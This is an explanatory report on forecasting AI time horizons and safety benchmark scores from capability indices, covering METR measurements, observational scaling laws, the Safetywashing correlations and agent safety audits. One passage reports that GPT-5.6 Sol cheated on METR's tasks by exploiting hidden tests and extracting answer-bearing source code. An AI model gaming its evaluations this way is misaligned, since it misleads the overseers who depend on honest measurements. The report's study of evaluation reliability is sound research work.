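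The table compares both sets of forecasts with METR's 50% horizons, using the values Donahue lists after METR's March correction. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, it shows the forecaster's personal estimates rather than the regression's direct output.

| Model | Forecast (hours) | METR (hours) | Forecast ÷ METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
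| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.25 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

All five forecasts were within a factor of two of METR's measurements, which is about what you'd expect from an R-squared of 0.85. They were much less useful for ranking the models. Epoch AI's fit ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of three models, but it came last in METR's results. The February forecaster expected Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex to be nearly equal, but METR measured a twofold difference.

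The February forecast also shows how much an index value can depend on what developers choose to publish. The forecaster had scores for both GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 on only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they scored 65% and 63%. But Anthropic had also published a very high score for Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that ranked hardest in the fit, so the regression put Opus 4.6 far ahead.

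The forecaster distrusted this result because developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do best. An index corrects for the difficulty of a benchmark, but not for weak results that a developer left out. With only three or four scores per model, one benchmark that favors the model can raise the estimate a lot. The forecaster therefore lowered both predictions and moved them closer together.

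Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks, including an unusually high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added these scores, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. GPT-5.3 Codex had a score on SWE-bench Pro and Opus 4.6 did not, so GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead, although neither model had any new results. The forecaster dated this revision 20 February, the day METR published its measurements. The original regression, which had Opus 4.6 ahead, had put the two models in the right order.

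Some of the error would have remained even with better index values. Donahue's index, which uses more scores, puts Opus 4.6 at 177.0 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 173.8. On Donahue's line for the 14 reasoning-era models, that gap corresponds to a horizon only about 20% longer for Opus 4.6.

### Forecasts for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

The forecasts for Mythos Preview came from a closer fit. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, fitted a line relating the AECI to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R-squared above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. The line predicted 50% and 80% horizons of 40.3 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and 18.8 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7.

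Timing matters because an analyst who already knows the result can adjust the fit to match it. The post used AECI values from the system card for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May. The same consultant's follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, confirms that METR's result came after the forecast.

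METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, beyond the range it could measure reliably, so the result fits the forecast of 40.3 hours but would also fit a forecast of 17 hours. Only the 80% horizon allowed a test. METR measured it at 3 hours 6 minutes, and the forecast for it was too high by a factor of about 1.8. The index tracked the 80% horizon less closely than the 50% horizon, for which the R-squared was above 0.99.

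An error of 1.8 times is about 0.83 doublings (2^0.83 ≈ 1.8). The forecast therefore put Mythos Preview a little over three months further along the trend than METR's measurement did if horizons double every four months, or about four months further if they double every five. This conversion assumes that 80% horizons grow at the same rate as 50% horizons, and METR describes the two trends as very similar.

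Part of the difference may be real, because the forecast and the measurement were for different versions of the model. METR tested an early version from February or March, while the AECI value described the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. In a follow-up, the consultant notes that AISI found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cyber tests, and suggests a similar gap is plausible for software engineering. METR would have to test the launch version to settle the question.

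The follow-up also repeated the fit with AECI values that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 4.8, which apparently drew on 11 evaluations instead of 25. The predictions for Mythos Preview fell to 33.8 and 4.6 hours, which reduces the error on the 80% horizon to a factor of about 1.5. This revision came after METR's result, so it does not count as a successful forecast, but it shows that the choice of benchmarks can change the prediction by a sixth. The predictions for Opus 4.7 fell to 15.4 and 2.2 hours and remain untested because METR's tracker has no horizon for that model.

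Donahue made a separate forecast on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A straight line through the 14 reasoning-era models had an R-squared of 0.977 and predicted 16.4 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%. The 80% prediction is 13% below METR's measurement. However, Donahue also used an index score for the launch version. If that version's 80% horizon was longer than about 3.9 hours, the AECI forecast was closer than Donahue's.

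Donahue's alternative fits show that a curve can have a high R-squared and still predict poorly outside the range of the data. Six curves of different shapes, each fitted to all 19 models, had R-squared values above 0.9, but their predictions of Mythos Preview's 50% horizon ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The cubic curve had the highest R-squared, 0.978, but its prediction of 7.7 hours was the lowest and fell below METR's result of at least 16 hours. Mythos Preview scored about 10 points above Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the fit, so the data could not show which curve would hold at that score.

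### How precisely can METR measure the horizon?

A forecast can differ from the measured value because either one is wrong. When these forecasts were made, METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had about 230 tasks, with very few longer than 16 hours and none longer than 30. If a model completes most of them, its success rate falls to 50% at a length where the suite has few tasks, so the estimate of that length depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR added a warning about values above 16 hours when it published the Mythos Preview result.

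In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too high. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. Forecasters who used the older values therefore fitted too steep a line at the top of the range.

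The choice of tasks matters even more. The corrected 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes on only the tasks that METR keeps private. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. Donahue's line predicts a horizon of about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, which is below the full-suite estimate and above the private-task estimate.

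A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its performance improves. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without the failures on very easy tasks. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon is within the measurable range for more models, but it is nearly as sensitive to the method.

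The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest estimates in a noisy set are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR regards the size of the effect as very uncertain. Because this bias grows as models approach the end of the suite, a fitted line cannot absorb it as it could a bias that affected all models equally.

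Changes to the suite also affect models in the middle of the range. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 203 (Donahue's figure for Time Horizon 1.1), so Ho and colleagues' prediction of 181 minutes went from too high to too low. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original data that are between one and four hours long, the range that the best models passed through during 2025. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably.

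Cheating can affect the measured horizon more than any of these choices. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. Some of the model's submissions included exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests, and in one task the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

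The highest of these three values is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is around 18 months of progress, far more than the error in any of the forecasts for Mythos Preview. Almost any forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol would match one of the three values.

METR (2026) did not consider any of these horizon estimates robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. Benchmarks therefore helped an evaluator judge a model whose horizon it could not measure, which reverses the usual direction of inference. If evaluators use benchmark scores to decide which horizon is plausible, that horizon is no longer an independent check on a forecast made from the same scores.

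## When does forecasting through an index beat extending the metric's own trend?

METR has measured time horizons for enough models that a forecaster can extend the trend directly, as Cotra did. Most safety metrics have far fewer measurements, often only two or three per developer, so forecasting the index and converting the result to the safety metric may work better than extending a trend from so few points.

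### The two forecasts

The own-trend forecast fits a straight line to the developer's past values of the metric and extends it:

Ŷ = c + d × t

The hat marks a forecast, t is the release date of the next model, and c and d are the intercept and slope of the line. This forecast does not use the index.

The index forecast is

Ŷ = a + b × Â + r × (last residual)

Here Â is the forecast of the next model's index value, usually made from the developer's past index values. The constants a and b come from the level fit. The last residual is the one for the developer's latest measured model, and r is the fraction of it, between 0 and 1, that the forecaster expects to recur.

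Suppose a is −80, b is 0.8, and a developer's last model scored 150 on the index and 46% on a test of cyberattack skills. The level fit gives −80 + 0.8 × 150 = 40%, so the last residual is +6 points. If the next model is expected to reach 155 on the index, the fit gives 44%. With r at 0, the forecast is 44%, which treats the residual as a fluke. With r at 0.5, it is 47%. With r at 1, it is 50%, which is the last measured value plus b times the expected index gain.

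### A worked example of the errors

This example assumes noise (one standard deviation) of 6 points in the metric's measurements and 1 point in the index values. The conversion b is 0.8, the residual that the index doesn't explain is typically 5 points, and r is 0. Releases are equally spaced, and the true values of both the metric and the index rise in a straight line. Noise of 6 points is not extreme. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's own data was 18.7%, a gap of about 6 points.

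With two past releases, the metric's own trend is a straight line through the earlier measurement, Y₁, and the later one, Y₂, so the forecast for the next release is 2Y₂ − Y₁. This doubles the error in Y₂ and subtracts the error in Y₁. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the forecast is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 times the measurement noise, or 13.4 points.

The index forecast magnifies noise in the same way, but the index is less noisy than the metric. The error in Â is 2.24 × 1 = 2.24 index points, and multiplying by b gives 1.8 points of the metric. Combining this with the 5-point residual gives an error of √(1.8² + 5²) = 5.3 points.

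More releases help the own-trend forecast much more. Its noise multiplier falls from 2.24 with two releases to 1.05 with five. For n equally spaced releases, the square of the multiplier is (4n + 2) / (n(n − 1)).

| Past releases | Own-trend error | Index error | Largest residual at which the index wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

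Extra releases barely reduce the index error because they do not reduce the residual, which accounts for nearly all of it. The index loses its advantage with five releases once the residual exceeds about 6.2 points, and has already lost it with eight.

These are errors in forecasting the next model's true value. Scoring against the next published measurement adds that measurement's noise, which makes the two methods harder to tell apart. With five releases, the errors become 8.7 and 7.9 points.

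### What the example assumes about the residual

The example treats the residual as a lasting gap between this developer's models and the fitted line. A developer whose models always do 5 points better than the line predicts from their index values can have a perfectly straight trend of its own, so a forecast from that trend already includes the gap.

If the residual is instead a new deviation at each release, the metric's true values no longer lie on a straight line. The own-trend errors rise to 18.2 points with two releases and 9.6 with five, while the index errors stay at 5.3 and 5.1. The index forecast is more accurate however large the residual is, because the same deviations add even more error to the own-trend forecast.

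A persistent residual justifies setting r above 0, but not at 1, because the latest residual includes noise from the latest measurement. In the example with two releases, setting r to 0.4 cuts the index error from 5.3 to 4.1. Setting it to 1 raises the error to 6.1, because the forecast then includes all 6 points of noise. The best value of r is roughly the share of the residual's variance that persists, here 25 / (25 + 36), or about 0.4.

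Averaging the two forecasts has much the same effect. With five releases, a weight of about 0.4 on the own-trend forecast and 0.6 on the index forecast gives an error of 3.9 points, the same error as r = 0.4.

The example also favours the index by treating a and b as known. The forecaster has to estimate them from a limited set of models, and an error in b matters more the further the next model lies from the centre of that set. If b has a standard error of 0.4 and the next model is 10 index points above the centre, this contributes an error of 4 points. That raises the index error with five releases from 5.1 to 6.5, slightly worse than the own-trend forecast.

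### When the index helps

If k is the noise multiplier (2.24 for two releases, 1.05 for five), the index forecast with r = 0 has the smaller error when

(residual)² < k² × [(metric noise)² − b² × (index noise)²]

The right-hand side is large when the metric is noisy or when k is large because there are few past measurements. An index is therefore most useful for metrics that evaluators measure rarely or imprecisely. If the metric in the example had a noise of 1 point instead of 6, extending its own trend from just two releases would give an error of 2.2 points, and using the index would make the forecast worse.

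The formula assumes that a gain in the index comes with a gain in the metric. That requires a shared cause, such as better coding skill raising both an index and a model's success at network attacks. Two measures can also correlate without a shared cause, because both rose over the same years. The index forecast will then look accurate as long as each keeps its old pace, but it adds no information to the metric's own trend. The two forecasts differ when, for example, a release gains 10 index points instead of the expected 5. If b is 0.8, the index forecast rises by an extra 4 points, and that correction is right only if whatever produced the extra index gain also affects the metric.

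The conversion from index to metric also has to stay the same from one release to the next. Changes in testing can break it even if the models develop smoothly. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared two scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Switching from a bare command line to OpenAI's Codex CLI raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7% and raised the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano's from 37.4% to 52.1%, which put nano ahead of GPT-5.4-mini. Changing scaffolds between two releases could therefore move the metric by 4 to 15 points with no change in the index, and no single correction would suit all the models.

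A straight-line conversion from the index to a metric fails near the metric's floor or ceiling. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 per ECI point, like WeirdML, one extra index point raises the score by about 2 percentage points when the score is 50%, but by only 0.4 points when it is 95%. Forecasters can fit an S-shaped curve instead, but they still can't get information from a metric that has reached its maximum, as the success rate on Zero Energy has for the strongest models.

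The index can also have an advantage in timing, because a new model's index value is often out on launch day and the forecaster can then use it in place of Â. In the example this lowers the two-release error only from 5.3 to 5.1 points, because there the index follows its trend exactly. If releases instead typically landed 5 index points above or below their trend, not knowing the next index value would add 4 points of error, for a total of 6.6. Waiting for launch day would bring the total back to 5.1. Before launch, the index helps only if it is easier to forecast than the metric, which is plausible for a score that averages out the noise of many benchmarks.

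### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is a well-known precedent for predicting a hard-to-measure ability from a general capability score. It studies how abilities change with scale without training new models. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) within one family of models that share a training recipe. They don't transfer well between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute.

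Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R-squared above 0.9. Families therefore seemed to differ in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but the relationship between capability and performance on other tasks could be the same for all of them.

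For that link they used

score = σ(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)

where S₁ to S₃ are a model's values on the three components and the other constants come from a fit to the task of interest. The sigmoid deals with the bend near the floor and ceiling.

To test the formula, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They used tasks on which small models score near chance and large ones suddenly do well, such as unscrambling words. The components predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than compute did. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024, and they still held that September when the team checked them against 20 models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B.

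In the test closest to safety metrics, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models' results on two collections of agent tasks. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's results on both and Claude 2's on one. The programming benchmark had a large weight in both fits. There were only three held-out results, and in each case the forecaster already knew the stronger model's benchmark scores, which made the problem easier. The test supports converting a known capability score (A) into a prediction of the metric (Y), but leaves open whether anyone can forecast A.

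### Six methods and a backtest

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for the harder task of predicting the best score any agent will have reached by a given date.

Two of the methods work in one step, fitting a sigmoid that predicts a benchmark score directly from either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The release-date version extends the metric's own trend, using an S-shaped curve instead of a line.

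The other four take two steps. They first use a straight line to predict a general capability score from either release date or compute, then use a sigmoid to convert that score into a benchmark score. For the capability score, Pimpale and colleagues used either the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues' approach or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Pairing each score with each input gives the four combinations.

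If Elo changes linearly over time and the benchmark score is a sigmoid in Elo, then the benchmark score is also a sigmoid in time, so the two-step forecast has the same shape as the one-step forecast. The methods differ in the data they use to fit the curve. A one-step forecast of the frontier can use only the few leading models with results on the target benchmark. In a two-step forecast, leading models that have an Elo rating but no target results can also help to estimate the pace of progress, and weaker models can help to estimate how Elo converts to a benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues list the small number of frontier models as a limitation of their forecasts and say that the two-step approach partly makes up for it.

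They compared the six methods by backtesting, fitting each method to earlier models and scoring its predictions for later ones. The data were 38 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open-weight models. For their real forecasts, they used the method that predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo. They describe it as competitive in the backtest but don't claim it was the most accurate. They chose it partly because release dates and Elo ratings are public for most frontier models, whereas developers often keep training compute secret.

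The backtest supports the later forecasts only indirectly. The leaderboard's benchmarks consist of questions and instructions, while the forecasts were for agents that use tools to work through long tasks. A method that reliably converts Elo into exam scores could still convert it badly into agent performance.

### Forecasts for early 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (coding), Cybench (security) and RE-Bench (machine learning, where a score of 1.0 matches a human expert). They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation forecasts assume a simple scaffold, which the team had run with 17 models on SWE-bench Verified. The high-elicitation forecasts use the best publicly reported results. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation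 results, so it has only a low-elicitation forecast.

Epoch AI reports the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of several hundred participants in a forecasting survey. The survey is a useful comparison because participants could use any method.

| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
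| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, and the one for Cybench was 16 points too low. Both used the same Elo forecast. An error in that forecast would have pushed both in the same direction, so at least one of the errors must come largely from the conversion from Elo to benchmark score.

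The survey participants made similar mistakes on these two benchmarks, so the errors were not unique to forecasting through an index. Epoch AI suspects that many participants underestimated Cybench scores because they did not extend the benchmark's existing trend and because they expected developers to be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. The survey was far more accurate on RE-Bench, but its participants were predicting the best score by any method, while Pimpale and colleagues were predicting only what a lightly tuned agent would achieve. The comparison is also loose because the RE-Bench result covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

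The maintainers of SWE-bench Verified run every model with the same simple agent, which has only a command line, so their results are a fairer test of the low forecast than the best score is. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, at the top with 76.8%, which means the low forecast was almost 23 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues used a different agent, and the maintainers caution that even different versions of their own agent may not give comparable results. But a difference between two simple agents is unlikely to explain an error this large.

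The forecast gap between simple and optimised scaffolds was 33 points, but the actual gap was about 4. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of something like this. Almost all the models in their fits had improved mainly through larger pre-training runs, but developers were by then starting to train models by reinforcement learning on agent tasks and to let them reason for longer before answering. Such a model can perform much better as an agent than its Elo rating suggests, because Elo comes from votes on chat answers. The relationship between Elo and agent performance would then have changed just as the forecasts began.

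The measured outcome on Cybench depends on the version of the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an average single-attempt success rate of 82% on 39 of the 40 challenges. *Section 3*, a summary of the company's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the same model 89% on a subset of 35 challenges. The high forecast was 16 points below the first score and 23 points below the second.

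Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach certain scores. They resampled their data 10,000 times and refitted the curves each time, which gave a range of dates.

| Threshold | Predicted date | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 93.9% listed in April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 |
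| 1.0 on RE-Bench, low elicitation | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 by the end of 2025 |

The first prediction was close. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an unofficial ranking, lists Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026. Agents reached the RE-Bench threshold about a year early, well inside an interval of almost eight years. They reached the Cybench threshold before its interval began, although the 100% score again covers only the subset of 35 challenges.

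The intervals came from resampling models that all followed the old curve, so they included the uncertainty from having few models but not the risk that future models would follow a different curve. That risk mattered most, and leaving it out made the intervals too narrow.

The forecast for simple scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, which predicted a score of 90% in January 2028, was the furthest off. By 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier, three models had scored above 96% with the maintainers' simple agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

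A forecaster could have reduced the error by checking the residuals as new models came out. If reasoning models were already scoring above the fitted curve in 2025, an r above 0 would have carried part of that gap into the next forecast, and refitting the conversion on recent models alone would have carried more. Both methods need a few new measurements of the metric, so an index can reduce the safety testing a forecast requires but can't replace it.

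## Which safety metrics rise with general capability across models?

A capability index can forecast a safety metric only if the metric changes with general capability in a regular way. Researchers test this by correlating models' scores on a safety benchmark with a measure of the models' general capability. The correlations range from about +0.9 to −0.9, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its correlation.

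### The Safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement. For example, a developer might train a larger model, see its safety benchmark score rise, and advertise the rise as safety progress.

The researchers studied 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. For each group, they computed a capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language understanding. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then took the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance among the chat models and 78% among the base models.

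They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
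| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
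| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. The 12 capability benchmarks had correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 with the chat models' capability score, even though that score was calculated from them. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general capability about as closely as ordinary capability benchmarks did. Around half of all the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability.

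Some of these safety metrics could also count as capability benchmarks. Researchers use GPQA to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do, but it is a science exam, and Ho and colleagues include a version of it in their capability index. *Safetywashing* uses Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment with human preferences and reports a correlation of 0.62 with general capability. Pimpale and colleagues used the same ratings as their capability score.

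Scores on two parts of the same benchmark can also correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people from different groups. Chat models' scores had a correlation of −0.37 with capability on questions where the text left the answer ambiguous. The correlation was 0.77 when the text supplied enough information to answer, because those questions test reading comprehension.

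The large negative figure for WMDP means that more capable models know more about dangerous subjects, as expected. The sycophancy result is less obvious, since a more capable model could in principle be better at recognising when the user is wrong. Either metric would be reasonable to forecast from an index, because a correlation of −0.89 is as useful for prediction as one of +0.89.

### What should count as safety progress?

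Ren and colleagues propose that developers should claim safety progress only when they have improved safety by more than a general gain in capability would. They call such improvement differential safety progress. They also want designers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capability and to look for properties not closely tied to capability. They reason that developers will keep making models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on the problems that greater capability would not solve.

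Designers can measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, separately from general capability. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome. It combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the first gets a better (lower) Brier score.

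On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, chat models' Brier scores correlated at 0.96 with their accuracy. A measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. Someone comparing models by Brier score would therefore mostly be comparing their accuracy.

A capability index is good at predicting the safety benchmarks that rise with capability, which Ren and colleagues consider the least informative about safety progress. As designers get better at removing the influence of capability from a benchmark, an index becomes less able to predict its results.

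The study acknowledges that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well. A very noisy test would have a low correlation with everything. Sampling error is also large with only 26 models. A standard 95% interval around the −0.31 correlation for human-written jailbreaks runs from about −0.63 to +0.08, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent.

### Does the correlation reflect the benchmark or past training?

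These correlations may partly reflect how developers have trained their models so far. Newer models tend to be more capable, and developers have usually given them more safety training as well, so a safety score could rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve it. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could become positive without any change to the benchmark. An analyst can also change a correlation by including more models with unusually strong safety training.

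The study's data somewhat weaken this objection. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, and range from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. Their capability scores cover about four fifths of the range across all 26 models. Developers usually train models in the same family similarly, so much of the variation in capability within Qwen1.5 probably comes from size rather than newer safety methods. Correlations within Qwen1.5 alone would be a cleaner test.

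The base models have had no safety training as assistants, but their scores on TruthfulQA, QuALITY, sycophancy and WMDP correlate with general capability about as closely as those of the chat models. Growing investment in safety training therefore can't be the main reason for these correlations.

The objection is much stronger for jailbreaks. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.79 with capability among base models but only −0.31 among chat models. A plausible explanation is that stronger base models give more competent answers to harmful requests, while chat models have learned to refuse some of those requests, and developers differ in how well they teach refusal. If so, the correlation depends heavily on developers' choices.

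Comparing base and chat models can't show whether a correlation will survive the next change in training methods, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring it again after each such change. The trend in TruthfulQA scores has already reversed once. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that scores at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated more popular misconceptions, but began to rise with still larger models. Extrapolating the early trend would have predicted the wrong sign.

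### How the choice of score can decide the answer

In July 2026, Wang and Han audited four safety benchmarks for agents. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents' behaviour and judges whether each is unsafe. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Wang and Han ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers, and also tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA.

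The table shows how several R-Judge scores correlated with general knowledge across 20 models. Recall is the share of unsafe records that a model flags, and specificity is the share of safe records that it passes as safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. F1, R-Judge's official score, combines recall with precision, the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
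|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Specificity and balanced accuracy rank two models from the same family in opposite order. GPT-4.1-nano had a specificity of 0.79 and a balanced accuracy of 0.59, while the larger GPT-4.1 had 0.61 and 0.76. These scores imply that nano caught about 39% of the unsafe records and GPT-4.1 about 91%. Nano raised fewer false alarms mainly because it flagged fewer records of any kind. Specificity therefore depends largely on how readily a model answers "unsafe", while balanced accuracy better measures whether it can distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. That ability seems to improve with general knowledge.

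F1 has a different weakness, which is that a model can get a fairly high score by answering "unsafe" every time. If a share π of the records is unsafe, such a model has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, which gives an F1 of 0.69. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five had some ability to distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

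A forecaster could therefore conclude from the same test data that recognition of unsafe behaviour tracks a capability index closely or barely at all, depending on the score. The right score depends on the intended use. Someone choosing a model to monitor other agents may want separate scores for missed dangers and false alarms, and the index may predict only one of them.

The number of models can matter as much as the choice of score. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, roughly the share that two unrelated rankings would produce by chance. The 18-model result was also unstable, since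 leaving out a single developer could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

The correlation between specificity and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell as the sample grew, from 0.85 in the first nine models that Wang and Han tested to 0.16 in the full set of 20.

Scoring rules can also make an incapable model look safe. AgentHarm gives points for completing a harmful task, so a model that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, though it was one of the weakest on GPQA. On InjecAgent, it gave valid output in only 116 of 300 tests and resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116. Its score would rise to 74% if every invalid output counted as safe and fall to 12% if every one counted as a successful attack. Less knowledgeable models tended to produce more invalid output, so the rule for scoring it could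 change how safety appears to vary with capability.

### Dangerous capabilities

Dangerous capabilities have the clearest relationship with general capability. *Safetywashing* found that the cybersecurity part of WMDP had a correlation of −0.86 with capability among chat models and −0.88 among base models. The study reversed the scores, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models consistently knew more about cybersecurity. The figures for biology and chemistry were similar. However, WMDP tests knowledge, and a model can answer questions about an attack without being able to carry one out.

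AISI's cyber evaluations are closer to practical use. They include finding vulnerabilities in code and developing malware, and AISI groups the tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. AISI reports that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In May 2026, AISI added that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

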